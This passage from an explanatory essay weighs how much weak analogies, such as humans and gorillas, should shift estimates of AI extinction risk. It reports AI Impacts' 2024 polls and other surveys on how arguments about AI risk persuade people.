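| 1 (irrelevant) | 10% |
| 1.5 (weak alarming analogy) | 14% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 (strong evidence) | 53% |

A weak analogy should therefore change people's estimates a little, and an equally weak one on the other side should reverse that change. An increase of four percentage points matters when the outcome is a catastrophe, but it is far too small to make a sceptic expect disaster.

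Several weak analogies can add up to substantial evidence if they are independent. Five, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the probability from 10% to about 46%. But the cases of the gorillas, the mammoths and the Neanderthals are not independent, because all three concern the spread of one species, ours. A reader of AI Impacts' list of ten arguments raised the same problem about arguments for AI risk in general, and AI Impacts acknowledges that the ten often don't rely on independent evidence.

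People can also count the same evidence twice. Nearly everyone already knows that humans dominate other animals. Someone who took this into account when estimating the risk at 10% shouldn't raise that estimate after hearing the comparison with gorillas, unless it draws their attention to something they had overlooked.

### What persuades people

Comparisons can influence people without giving them good evidence. LawAI describes a 2011 study in which some participants read a passage that called crime a "beast" and others read one that called it a "virus". The "beast" group was more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, though a majority in both groups favoured it.

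AI Impacts tested arguments about AI risk in 2024 and published the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. It ran four online polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the largest. AI Impacts recruited people in America through a service called Positly and called the project small and scrappy. Participants did the following:

1. They estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity.
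2. They read one of eleven arguments. Ten were real arguments for AI risk, and the other was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.
3. They rated how compelling the argument was, from 1 to 5.
4. They estimated the probability again.

In the largest poll, 65% of people gave the same estimate both times, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised the average by about 1.3 percentage points. Before people read anything, their answers varied a lot depending on whether they typed a number, moved a slider or chose from a set of ranges.

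The second species argument was in the middle group for how much it raised people's estimates. The most effective arguments were about people misusing their power, AI helping to create dangerous technologies, and events moving too fast for humans to control. But with 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people would have read each one, so small differences in the ranking may be due to chance.

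The music argument ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates of the risk but third from the top for how compelling people found it. A comment on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggests that people may have rated it as a good argument about music. If so, the ratings are a poor guide to whether an argument about AI risk is any good. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then lowered their estimate of the risk from 26% to 0%.

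The argument from expert opinion was the least effective. It mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, so people who started with a higher estimate had a reason to lower it. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments caused this, because estimates rose overall in the polls without counterarguments.

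The poll shows that a short argument rarely changes people's minds, and that its presentation can matter as much as its content. It can't show whether the second species argument is sound, because the comparison with gorillas would be no better as evidence about AI even if the argument had raised everyone's estimate by 30 points.

Other surveys have the same limitation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme. They recommend talking about more immediate concerns, such as jobs and mental health. That may be good advice for a campaign, but the results aren't evidence of how likely extinction is.

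*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered surveys both before and after the event, the median estimate of existential risk afterward was 70% if AI development continues unimpeded. The median in the AI Impacts polls was 11%, but those polls asked different questions, and the people at the event were not typical of the public.
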